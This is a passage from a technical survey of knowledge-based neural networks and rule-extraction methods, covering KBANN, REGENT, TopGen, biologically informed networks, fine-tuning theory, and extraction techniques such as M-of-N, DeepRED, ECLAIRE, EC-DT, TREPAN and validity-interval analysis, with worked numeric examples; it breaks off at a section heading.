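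Crossover could easily split up rules, so REGENT tends to keep strongly linked units together. It divides each parent's hidden units into two sets, A and B, starting near the output. The probability that a unit joins set A is the total absolute weight of its links to units already in A, divided by the total for A and B together. For example, a unit linked to one unit in A with a weight of 4 and to one in B with a weight of 0.1 has a 98 percent chance of joining A. REGENT also adjusts the biases so that each "and" remains an "and" and each "or" remains an "or".

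Opitz and Shavlik tested the systems on three DNA tasks: promoters, splice junctions and ribosome-binding sites. TopGen and REGENT each considered 500 networks.

| Task | Hidden units: KBANN, TopGen, REGENT | REGENT's error rate | Error reduction against KBANN | Error reduction against TopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome-binding sites | 18, 42, 70 | 8.2% | 12% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | 21, 28, 32 | 4.1% | 22% | 17% |
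| Promoters | 31, 40, 75 | 4.2% | 33% | 21% |

The original rules were still useful in this long search. When REGENT started from random networks, its error rates were 9.7, 6.3 and 5.1 percent, in the order of the table. The reductions in the table imply that plain KBANN had error rates of about 9.3, 5.3 and 6.3 percent. So on two of the three tasks, searching through 500 networks without the rules did no better than a single compiled network.

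Searching through 500 networks improved accuracy, but it took about four days of computer time and produced networks that were harder to read. When Opitz and Shavlik inspected some of them, they found large portions that either had no effect or duplicated other groups of units. They measured accuracy and size, but not whether the original units kept their meanings.

### Recovering two known theories

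Nobody knows the correct theory for real DNA, so it is hard to judge whether training has repaired the rules or found another way to fit the examples. Towell and Shavlik therefore used the MONK's problems, an artificial benchmark whose correct rules are known. It has 432 imaginary characters, one for each combination of head shape, body shape, smile, object held, jacket colour and tie.

In the first problem, a character is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. In the second, a monk has exactly two of six features: a round head, a round body, a smile, a sword, a red jacket and a tie. KBANN can express this as "at least two, and not at least three". The second problem is much harder for most learners. In an earlier comparison of machine-learning systems, 9 of 23 classified every character correctly on the first problem, and 4 of 25 did on the second.

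Towell and Shavlik damaged every rule in each theory by deleting conditions, adding unnecessary ones or replacing a correct condition with an unnecessary one. They also negated conditions in the first theory. In the second, they also changed the required number to "exactly" 1, 3, 4 or 5, or to "at least" some number from 1 to 5. This gave 5 damaged versions of the first theory and 15 of the second.

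They compiled each version and trained the network on a small share of the characters. They then extracted rules by two methods, M-of-N and the older SUBSET, and tested the network and both sets of rules on all 432 characters. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a fresh copy of the compiled network and a slightly larger training set. They repeated this procedure 25 times for each version the network could learn.

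A standard network with random starting weights needed 39 percent of the characters (about 168) to learn the first problem reliably and 47 percent (about 203) to learn the second. The compiled networks learned the first problem from all five damaged theories, but not always with fewer examples than the standard network. One needed about half of the characters, so starting with its damaged theory was worse than starting with no theory.

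On the second problem, the networks could not even fit their training examples in seven of the 15 cases. The failures occurred when Towell and Shavlik had swapped a condition, set the exact number above three or changed "exactly" to "at least". They had hoped that such a network would fall back to behaving like one without rules, but they report that it got stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error although a better solution exists further away.

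There may be a simpler explanation for the "at least" theories. KBANN compiles "at least N of these six" into a single unit. To compute "exactly two" when one condition is true and three are false, that unit would have to fire only if exactly one of the other two is true. This is the exclusive-or function, which no single unit can compute. Unless Towell and Shavlik gave these networks extra hidden units, training could not have succeeded.

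When the network learned the concept, extraction usually recovered the original theory. For the first problem, M-of-N extraction recovered the exact rules from four of the five damaged versions and added several useless conditions in the fifth. For the second problem, it found the correct rules whenever the network learned the concept. In all but one of the cases that the networks could learn, the extracted rules also needed fewer training examples than the network to become perfect. The network's remaining mistakes came from weak links that reflected chance patterns in the training examples, and extraction removed those links.

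This is better evidence for stable meanings than the remark about DNA networks, because a unit whose role had changed would be unlikely to yield the correct rule. But the conditions were favourable, since the theories were small and only slightly wrong, and the examples contained no errors. Towell and Shavlik also compared sizes only among rule sets that classified all 432 characters correctly.

### Networks wired from biological databases

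Biologically informed neural networks are a modern relative of KBANN. Their designers take the connections between units from databases of biological pathways, which are groups of genes and proteins that work together. A unit labelled with a pathway receives input only from the genes that the database lists for that pathway. Unlike in KBANN, prior knowledge usually determines only the connections, and the weights start at random values before training.

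Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested whether the biology in the wiring matters. They took published models and replaced the pathway links with random ones, keeping the same sparsity (the share of possible links that are absent), and ran each version 20 times. The random versions did as well as the originals, and significantly better in 3 of the 15 models. For five models, they also tried 30 different random wirings, which confirmed that the result did not depend on one lucky wiring.

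Random wiring identified disease-related genes about as well as wiring taken from a pathway database. In DeepKEGG, a model for cancer data, 21 of the 100 most important features were known to be related to tumours with the database wiring and 20 with random wiring. A sensible list of important genes is therefore poor evidence that the labelled units represent the pathways they are named after. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that these units may instead combine several unrelated signals.

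These results agree with Towell and Shavlik's finding that KBANN's layout did not help without its starting weights. The models contained no compiled weights, so the results do not show that compiled rules are useless. Caranzano and colleagues also did not directly test what any labelled unit computes.

In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (2026), Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues asked whether training can detect false knowledge. Their network, LEMBAS, models signalling inside cells, and each of its internal links represents an interaction from a database. They trained 50 networks, each with 100 random links added, for every combination of three datasets and three strengths of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights much like weight decay. If the penalty was strong enough, training weakened the false links more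 than the links from the database.

This is compatible with the success of random wiring because the two experiments pose different problems for the network. A completely rewired network has only random links, whereas in LEMBAS the false links compete with real ones that may explain the data better. In most such networks, however, training cannot add a missing link. Nordenstorm and colleagues regard their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model. A network can discard false links and still use the remaining ones in ways that do not match the biology.

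### What fine-tuning keeps from its starting weights

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine a more general version of the question by studying fine-tuning, which means training a network further on a new task, usually with less data than its first training used. Both papers use diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input i is multiplied by its own two weights, u_i and v_i, so its overall weight is β_i = u_i × v_i. The network multiplies each input by its overall weight and adds the results to produce the output.

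Such a network can often fit its training examples in many ways. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out which solution training selects when the two layers start out almost perfectly balanced. To a first approximation, it is the one with the lowest total cost, where each input contributes:

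    |β|                     if its weight started at zero
    |β| − sign(start) × β   if its weight started above or below zero

If a weight starts at 4, the penalty is zero for any final value of zero or above, and 2 for a final value of −1. If a weight starts at zero and ends at 1, the penalty is 1. Training therefore tends to preserve which inputs the network uses and in which direction, but not how strongly it uses them. Towell and Shavlik's penalty is stricter because it also applies when training removes a condition.

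Declèves and colleagues then calculated how many examples are enough to recover the correct weights when the data contain no noise. Apart from a constant factor and a small term for the desired level of certainty, the number is

    s + f + m log d

Here d is the number of inputs, and s is the number of relevant inputs. The number of irrelevant inputs with non-zero starting weights is f, which corresponds to unnecessary conditions in the rules. The number of relevant inputs whose weights start at zero or with the wrong sign is m, which corresponds to missing and inverted conditions. Each missing or inverted condition adds log d to the requirement, more than an unnecessary condition adds.

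KBANN's tests with damaged promoter rules showed a similar pattern, in which inverted conditions did the most harm and unnecessary ones did little. But with noisy data, unnecessary inputs may remain even if training stops at the ideal moment, so data alone may not remove every mistake an expert puts into a theory.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) found in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that the outcome also depends on the size of the weights before pretraining and on their balance between layers. Fine-tuning may largely ignore the pretrained features, reuse them with little change, or both reuse and refine them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers make it easier to both reuse and refine features. However, a network cannot both rely fully on its pretrained features and have the strongest possible preference for solutions that use few features.

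They tested these predictions on an image classifier that first learned 98 kinds of image and then had to distinguish two new ones. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved its accuracy on the new task, as predicted. This suggests testing different balances of weights between layers in compiled networks, since KBANN normally uses the same ω throughout.

Neither paper studies networks with inserted rules. Diagonal networks also have no hidden units that combine several inputs, so the theory covers whether single conditions survive training, but not whether a unit that combines many letters, such as the one for the minus-35 region, keeps its meaning.

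## Extracting rules from the weights

A trained promoter network has about 3,000 links, and whatever it has learned about promoters is in their weights. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods for turning such a network into rules by how much of its inside they use. Researchers still use their three categories:

- Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs.
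- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and learn rules from its answers.
- Eclectic, or mixed, methods examine the units but produce rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs.

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 methods, the first from 1988. Many followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has revived as people have tried to explain deep networks. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N extraction as decompositional, while *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) classifies it as eclectic.

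### Searching for sets of links

A KBANN unit turns on when its net input exceeds its bias. If the units that feed it are always fully on or fully off, each link carries either its whole weight or nothing. The simplest way to find the unit's rules is to look for sets of conditions that push the net input above the bias whatever the values of the other inputs. Towell and Shavlik call this the subset method.

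Suppose the unit for A has links from B, C and D with weight ω and a link from E with weight −ω, and its bias is 1.5ω. No single condition is enough. B and C together supply 2ω, but an active E would reduce this to ω, so they are enough only if E is false. B, C and D together supply 3ω, which leaves 2ω even if E is active. The search finds these rules:

    A ← B, C, not E
    A ← B, D, not E
    A ← C, D, not E
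    A ← B, C, D

It also finds A ← B, C, D, not E, but drops it because the last rule above already covers it. The four remaining rules all describe the same requirement, that at least three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" hold. A single M-of-N rule can replace them:

    A ← 3 of {B, C, D, not E}

The search becomes impractical for units with many links because n links form 2^n sets. Four links form only 16, but a unit connected to all 228 inputs of the promoter network has about 4 × 10^68. Even a perfect search could produce far too many rules. If a unit turns on when at least 10 of its 20 conditions hold, writing one rule for each set of 10 takes 184,756 rules.

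Every practical version therefore takes shortcuts. One, which misses no rules, relies on the fact that activations in these networks are never negative, so a link with a negative weight can only give a negated condition. Another limits the length of the rules. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who published a subset method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule, but still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. A length limit also misses any rule that needs more conditions. Towell and Shavlik estimated that even the lowest safe limit for one of the DNA tasks could mean checking more than 100,000 sets.

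They limited the number of rules instead. Their version, SUBSET, looks for a fixed number of sets of positive links that exceed the bias. For each set, it then looks for a fixed number of sets of negative links that would cancel its effect. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from the promoter network, compared with only 14 rules in the original promoter theory. It extracted 364 rules with 1,072 conditions from the splice-junction network.

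### M-of-N extraction

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from SUBSET often contained hidden M-of-N rules, as in the example above. They designed a second method to find such rules directly. It assumes that links with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of active links in each group matters. It has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** For each unit, repeatedly merge the two closest groups of link weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
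2. **Average.** Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. **Eliminate.** Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit turns on. Then run the training examples through the network and also remove any group that none of them needs.
4. **Re-optimise the biases.** Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the biases by backpropagation, with a steeper activation function that makes each unit behave more like an on-off switch.
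5. **Write rules.** Turn each unit into a rule that holds if the weighted count of its true conditions exceeds the bias.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, replace the weights and the bias with plain M-of-N conditions.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the steps with a unit Z that has seven links and a bias of 10.9. After averaging, the links from A, C and F have a weight of 6.1 and those from B, D, E and G a weight of 1.1. The four weak links together add at most 4.4. With one strong link active, the net input is therefore at most 10.5, still below the bias. Two strong links supply 12.2 and need no help. The weak links never make a difference, so the method removes them, and the rule is

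    Z ← 2 of {A, C, F}

Seven links treated separately have 128 on-off combinations. If they form one group of three interchangeable links and another of four, there are only 4 × 5 = 20 cases to check. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time of the whole method grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while the running time of the subset search grows exponentially. Their estimate is approximate because the length of the retraining in step 4 is unpredictable.

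The other example in their 1993 paper keeps two groups. The conclusion A holds if

    5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

Two conditions from the first group give 10.2, which is enough. One from the first group and two from the second give 12.1, and all three from the second give 10.5. One from each group gives only 8.6. The weighted rule therefore splits into three:

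    A ← 2 of {B, C, D, E}
    A ← 1 of {B, C, D, E}, 2 of {X, Y, Z}
    A ← X, Y, Z

Without M-of-N conditions, these would be 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. The method leaves a weighted rule unchanged if simplifying it would take more than five rules.

This happened often in the promoter network. The method extracted nine rules, one for promoters and four for each of the two contact regions, but five of the eight region rules remained weighted sums. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", though much clearer than 3,000 links. The rules also contain information that the original theory lacked. In one rule for the minus-10 region, a T at a certain position counts in favour, while a C or G there prevents the rule from applying.

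Overall, the method extracted fewer rules than the original theories contained, with about the same number of conditions. This comparison slightly favors the method, because Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before the last step, which can turn one rule into several.

### Where the assumptions fail

M-of-N extraction, like the subset search, assumes that activations are close to 0 or 1. This is not always true in KBANN, where a unit may output only 0.88 when its compiled rule holds. Suppose A and C in the seven-link example are hidden units with that output and the other inputs are off. Their total weighted input to Z is 2 × 6.1 × 0.88 = 10.7, just below the bias of 10.9. Z is then true under the extracted rule, but the network's output for Z is below one half. Towell and Shavlik do not consider the assumption very restrictive, because a steeper activation function makes units behave almost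 like switches.

The other assumption is that units keep their original meanings, which training does not guarantee.

Averaging can also change the network's answers. Suppose the four links with weight 5.1 in the second example originally had weights of 5.2, 5.2, 5.0 and 5.0. The two weaker links add up to 10, which does not exceed the bias. After averaging, they add up to 10.2, which does. Retraining the bias cannot undo this, because the two weaker links now have the same weight as the two stronger ones.

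The method also depends on how KBANN builds its networks. Compiled links start with equal weights, which tend to stay in loose clusters, while the weights of a randomly initialised network usually do not cluster. Towell and Shavlik suggested training other networks with a method by Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton that draws weights together, which might make those networks suitable too.

### Sound extraction from CILP networks

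The Wisconsin methods can produce rules that the network does not follow. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) presented a method for extracting rules with default negation and proved it sound, meaning that the network follows every extracted rule.

Their method partially orders the possible inputs so that one test can settle many cases. For example, suppose a single CILP unit has inputs a, b, c and d with weights 4, 3, −2 and 1, and a bias of 4. True is 1, false is −1, and an output of at least 0.5 counts as true. Because c has a negative weight, we can treat "not c" as a condition with weight 2. Every condition that holds then raises the net input, so adding a true condition to a combination that turns the unit on cannot turn it off, and removing one from a combination that fails cannot turn it on.

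The search starts with all four conditions true and makes them false one at a time:

| Conditions that fail | Net input minus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 1.00 |
| d | 4 | 0.96 |
| not c | 2 | 0.76 |
| b | 0 | 0.00 |
| a | −2 | −0.76 |
| not c and d | 0 | 0.00 |

The unit is not on when b fails, so there is no need to test any other combination in which b fails, and the same goes for a. Six tests therefore settle all sixteen combinations. The unit needs both a and b, and tolerates the failure of either "not c" or d, but not both:

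    conclusion ← a, b, not c
    conclusion ← a, b, d

The same search works on a whole network if each input always pushes the output in the same direction. For these networks, which Garcez and colleagues call regular, the method is also complete, meaning it finds every rule the network follows. In other networks, an input may support the conclusion through one hidden unit and oppose it through another. The method then extracts rules from smaller, regular parts of the network and combines them.

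Combining them preserves soundness but can lose completeness. A hidden unit that counts as true may output anything from A_min to 1. A rule guaranteed to hold must therefore work even if the output is only A_min, and this excludes some cases where the real output is high enough.

The search can still take exponential time. If a unit has 20 equal weights and turns on when any 10 of its conditions are true, 184,756 different combinations are just enough to turn it on. The ordering removes many tests but still leaves too many, unless the method also uses the fact that the conditions are interchangeable.

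Lehmann (2005), in *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, assumed that the network computes the immediate-consequence operator of some unknown program and looked for that program using only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights.

### Decision trees for each layer

Most early methods handled only one hidden layer. DeepRED extends one of them, CRED, to any number of layers. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activations of all units. It then works backwards from the output, learning decision trees that describe each layer in terms of the one before.

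In an example from Zilke and colleagues, the first tree gives this rule:

    class 1 ← h2 > 0.5, h1 ≤ 0.6

Here h1 and h2 are the activations of two hidden units. A second tree then describes when h2 > 0.5 in terms of the inputs i0 and i1:

    h2 > 0.5 ← i0 > 0.5
    h2 > 0.5 ← i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = a
    h2 > 0.5 ← i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = b

Another tree does the same for h1 ≤ 0.6. Finally, DeepRED substitutes the new rules into the rule for class 1 so that only inputs remain. If h1 ≤ 0.6 has two rules, the rule for class 1 becomes 3 × 2 = 6 rules, one for each pairing.

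This multiplication repeats at each layer. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition can be replaced by any of three rules that have two conditions each. This gives 27 rules with six conditions. After one more layer with the same numbers, there are 19,683 rules with twelve conditions. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions as it goes, but this is often not enough. In tests on five networks, 54 of 141 runs exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory and another 11 took longer than 24 hours. On a network with 784 inputs that recognises handwritten digits, only four of 21 runs succeeded, all of them after less important inputs were removed.

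One of the five networks computed whether an odd number of its eight inputs were on. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED recovered a correct description consisting of 128 rules with eight conditions each. No set of ordinary rules from inputs to output can be smaller for this function. The description is long mostly because it leaves out intermediate steps. A program that compares the inputs in pairs, then compares the results, and so on needs only seven comparisons. Each comparison takes two rules with two conditions, for a total of 14 rules and 28 conditions instead of 1,024. KBANN's rules keep such intermediate steps because its hidden units have names, but the hidden units in an ordinary deep network have none, so DeepRED rewrites everything in terms of the inputs.

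*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule, it then learns a tree that predicts from the inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold. In the example, one tree would describe when h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6 are both true, so there would be no separate rules for the two conditions to combine. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and decides new cases by majority vote. With the paper's tree learner, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the number of units per layer and the cube of the number of examples.

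The table compares ECLAIRE with an updated DeepRED and with REM-D, a more efficient version of DeepRED that merges rules as soon as it extracts them. It shows the average number of rules over five runs.

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two inputs, with eight irrelevant ones | 9,150 | 3,337 | 87 |
| Breast cancer, subtype by tissue staining | 4,141 | 1,573 | 48 |
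| Breast cancer, subtype by tissue structure | 599 | 71 | 30 |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 5,143 | 3,617 | 396 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 263 | 1,183 | 1,485 |
| Recognising 26 letters | 16,203 | 13,144 | 1,219 |

ECLAIRE produced the fewest rules on every task except MiniBooNE. DeepRED and REM-D could finish that task within the six-hour limit only with very small trees, which left out much of what the network had learned.

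DeepRED's averages don't show how much its results varied between runs. On the exclusive-or task, the standard deviation was about 16,000 rules, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the substitution step. Small changes in the data can produce quite different trees, and multiplying the trees together magnifies the differences.

ECLAIRE's rule sets are still far from minimal. Four rules are enough for the exclusive-or task, one for each combination of high and low values of the two relevant inputs. On the other five tasks, a single tree trained directly on the network's answers produced fewer rules than ECLAIRE did. Users can shorten the list by giving ECLAIRE less data. With half of the training examples, it extracted about half as many rules, and their agreement with the network fell by no more than half a percentage point.

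DeepRED and ECLAIRE learn rules from the network's internal activations on the training examples rather than from its weights, so the rules are not guaranteed to describe the network's behaviour on other inputs.

### Exact trees from ReLU networks

In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, the weights describe exactly what the network computes. A ReLU outputs its net input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once we know which hidden units are active, the net input to the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) uses this in a method called EC-DT, which converts a network into a decision tree that tests whether each hidden unit in turn is active.

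The lamp with two staircase switches shows how this works. Let x1 and x2 be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. One hidden unit has net input x1 − x2, the other has x2 − x1, and the output adds their activations. The tree has four branches:

| x1 − x2 > 0 | x2 − x1 > 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | impossible |
| yes | no | x1 − x2 |
| no | yes | x2 − x1 |
| no | no | 0 |

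The conditions on the first branch contradict each other, so EC-DT deletes it. The remaining branches give the network's exact output for any inputs, including values between 0 and 1. EC-DT tests weighted sums of several inputs, whereas DeepRED's trees compare one value at a time with a threshold. One weighted-sum test can represent a slanted boundary that would need a long staircase of single-input tests.

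A network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n branches, although many of them are contradictory and can't occur. For one hidden layer of 100 units, 2^100 is about 10^30, but with two inputs, at most 5,051 combinations of active units can occur. With ten inputs, the limit is about 19 trillion.

Nguyen and colleagues tested small networks with two hidden layers of five units each. Ten hidden units allow 1,024 branches. After pruning, the trees averaged between 10 and 110 rules on one artificial dataset and 17 standard ones. Two networks that steered a simulated sheepdog, one to collect stray sheep and one to drive the flock, gave 232 and 282 rules. Each rule had between 9 and 11 tests, roughly one for each hidden unit.

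They also tried a mixed method, Extended C-Net, which converts the earlier layers exactly but learns an ordinary decision tree from the last hidden layer to the output. It gave fewer rules on most tasks, between 2 and 43 on average for the same 18 datasets, but they no longer described the network exactly.

An exact rule can be very hard to read. One task was to decide from a pixel's red, green and blue values whether it shows human skin. A rule from an ordinary decision tree trained on the network's answers classifies a pixel as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same task has eleven tests, the first of which is

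    −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23

Nguyen and colleagues found it easier to explain such rules by drawing the region of colours each one accepts. Drawing works for three colour values, especially with one held fixed, but it would not work for the 228 inputs of the promoter network.

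## Extracting rules from the network's answers

Pedagogical methods do not use the network's weights and treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem. The researcher chooses some inputs, records the network's answer to each, and fits a symbolic model, usually a decision tree, to these input-answer pairs.

An ordinary decision-tree program divides its examples at every test, so it has only a few left for choosing the tests near the bottom of the tree. A trained network can easily label as many new inputs as the learner needs, including for parts of the tree where few or no original examples remain.

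*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes BIO-RE, a method that runs every combination of true-or-false inputs through the network and then simplifies the resulting truth table. This is practical with few inputs, since twenty give about a million combinations. But a promoter sequence of 57 letters has about 2 × 10^34 variants, so for most tasks an extraction method has to choose which inputs to test.

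### Growing a tree with TREPAN

The best-known method of this type is TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks", which Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Pick the leaf of the tree where further growth could help most. The score of a leaf is reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
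3. If fewer than a minimum number of training examples reach the leaf (1,000 in the published experiments), draw new inputs to make up the difference and let the network label them.
4. Find the best test for these inputs, which may be an M-of-N condition, and split the leaf in two.
5. Close a new leaf for good if nearly all inputs there almost certainly get the same answer.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no open leaves remain or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

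In step 2, a leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs with 90 percent agreement scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10 percent with 50 percent agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first.

In step 3, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the leaf. It draws each feature's value from a separate model, based on frequencies for named values and a fitted smooth curve for numerical ones. If the training examples that reach a leaf differ significantly from those higher up the tree, TREPAN fits a new model to those examples alone.

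For step 5, Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, derives how many identical answers are enough:

    z² (1 − ε) / ε

Here ε is the tolerated share of exceptions, and z depends on the required confidence. For 5 percent exceptions and 95 percent confidence, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 51.4, so TREPAN closes the leaf after 52 identical answers but keeps it open if even one differs.

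### One split in numbers

Suppose 40 training examples reach a leaf, so TREPAN draws 960 more inputs to make 1,000. Only three true-or-false features, a, b and c, matter there, and the network outputs "yes" when at least two of them are true. If each of the eight combinations occurs 125 times, the network outputs "yes" for 500 of the 1,000 inputs. TREPAN compares tests by their information gain, which here ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a test that fully determines the output.

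| Test | Inputs that pass ("yes" answers) | Inputs that fail ("yes" answers) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 500 (375) | 500 (125) | 0.19 |
| 1 of {a, b} | 750 (500) | 250 (0) | 0.31 |
| 2 of {a, b} | 250 (250) | 750 (250) | 0.31 |
| 2 of {a, b, c} | 500 (500) | 500 (0) | 1.00 |

The search starts from the best single condition. It then adds one condition at a time, either leaving M unchanged or raising it by one, and keeps the two best candidates. From a, it reaches 1-of-{a, b} and 2-of-{a, b}, and adding c to either can give the perfect test. A tree limited to single conditions would need five tests for the same function.

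To draw inputs for the branch where this test holds, TREPAN makes randomly chosen conditions true until enough of them hold, then draws the remaining values freely. Here it sets two conditions and leaves the third to chance, so half of the new inputs satisfy all three, compared with only a quarter of the original inputs in that branch. The procedure therefore produces too many inputs that satisfy more conditions than the test requires, although Craven describes it as sampling from the joint distribution of the features given the constraints.

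### What TREPAN's trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters in a larger set of 468 sequences, recognizing protein-coding regions in DNA, and predicting the party of US members of Congress from their votes. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those that C4.5 learned directly from the data. All figures except the tree sizes are percentages on test examples.

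| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Tests per tree: C4.5, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5, 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2, 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0, 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1, 11.2 |

Learning from the network gave better trees than learning from the original labels, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's individual tests are longer than C4.5's because an M-of-N condition lists several features. Measured by the total number of features mentioned, its trees were about the same size as C4.5's for heart disease and voting, twice as large for promoters, and much smaller for protein coding.

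Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that controlled four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained the network without intending to extract rules from it. An extracted tree with four tests chose the same action as the network about 90 percent of the time, even under traffic patterns that were absent from TREPAN's data. Most disagreements occurred when the network's values for stopping and continuing were almost equal.

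The lift controller illustrates the main attraction of the approach, that it works with any model that answers queries. TREPAN needs no particular architecture or training method, and additional layers only make each query slower. Methods that describe every hidden unit produce more rules as the network grows, even if the function it computes is no more complicated. The size of TREPAN's tree depends on that function and on the limit the user sets.

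### Misleading queries

Craven tested the parts of TREPAN by removing them one at a time on six tasks. When the program drew inputs uniformly at random instead of from a model of the data, its trees agreed with the network considerably less on three tasks. When it used no new inputs, the trees were clearly worse on three tasks and about the same on two.

On the remaining task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN did considerably better without generating new inputs. The model was a set of twenty networks that started from KBANN's translation of an expert system's rules. Many features of a telephone line depend on one another, but TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it generated inputs describing lines that could not exist. If two true-or-false features always agree in the data and each is true half the time, independent draws make them disagree in half of the new inputs. With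 five such pairs, only one new input in 32 is realistic.

Fitting a separate model of the data at each leaf was supposed to capture some of these dependencies, but it made almost no difference on any task. Craven suggested using real unlabelled examples as queries where they are plentiful, as with DNA sequences, since the network can label them.

### Proving a rule with bounds

A tree that agrees with the network on thousands of queries may still disagree with it on the next one. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun (1995) instead used validity-interval analysis, which can prove that a proposed rule holds for every input it covers.

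The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some input satisfies the rule's conditions but gets a different answer, and assigns each unit an interval that must contain its activation. Linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that linear constraints allow, then narrows these intervals layer by layer, both forwards and backwards. If an interval becomes empty, no such input exists and the rule is proved.

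Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two logistic hidden units. For the first, the net input minus the bias is 4x − 2, and for the second it is 2 − 4x. One activation rises exactly as fast as the other falls, so they always add up to 1. The output unit has a weight of 4 from each and turns on when its net input exceeds 2. Its net input is always 4, so it is always on. To prove this, assume that it is off for some x:

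1. Going forwards, each hidden activation lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both could be 0.12 at once, the output's net input would be only 0.95, less than the 2 it needs to turn on, so these bounds do not rule out the assumption.
2. Going backwards, an output that is off requires the two hidden activations to add up to at most 0.5. Neither can be below 0.12, so neither can exceed 0.38.
3. The first hidden unit stays that low only if x is below about 0.38, and the second only if x is above about 0.62. No x satisfies both, so the assumption is false.

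An earlier method by Stephen Gallant propagated bounds only forwards and would have stopped at step 1.

The analysis only checks rules, so candidates have to be found another way. One way is to start from a single example and widen its conditions for as long as the proof succeeds. Thrun did this with a network that predicted where the tip of a robot arm would end up, to describe which joint angles would keep the arm from hitting the table. Under one rule, the arm was safe if its second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and its third at most 27.3 degrees. This rule alone covered 17 percent of all configurations. Close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, however, the rules became very specific. According to Thrun's table, the first 100 rules covered 48 percent of the space and the first 10,000 covered 84 percent. This conflicts with the text of the paper, where 11 rules cover over half of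 the space.

The method can also fail to prove a correct rule, because it handles each layer separately and may allow combinations of activations that no input produces. Thrun hoped that the method would scale to deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods accumulate, but doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network. Researchers who verify neural networks now use refined forms of bound propagation, usually to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer.

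Most surveys call validity-interval analysis pedagogical, although every step uses the network's weights. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) lists it directly after stating that pedagogical methods do not analyse weights. The usual reason for the label is the form of the rules. *X-TREPAN* (2015), for example, defines pedagogical methods as those whose rules map inputs directly to outputs, and the rules Thrun's method produces contain no hidden units. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify the method as eclectic, which fits better if methods are categorised by how much of the network's internals they use.

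### Later methods and NeuroRule

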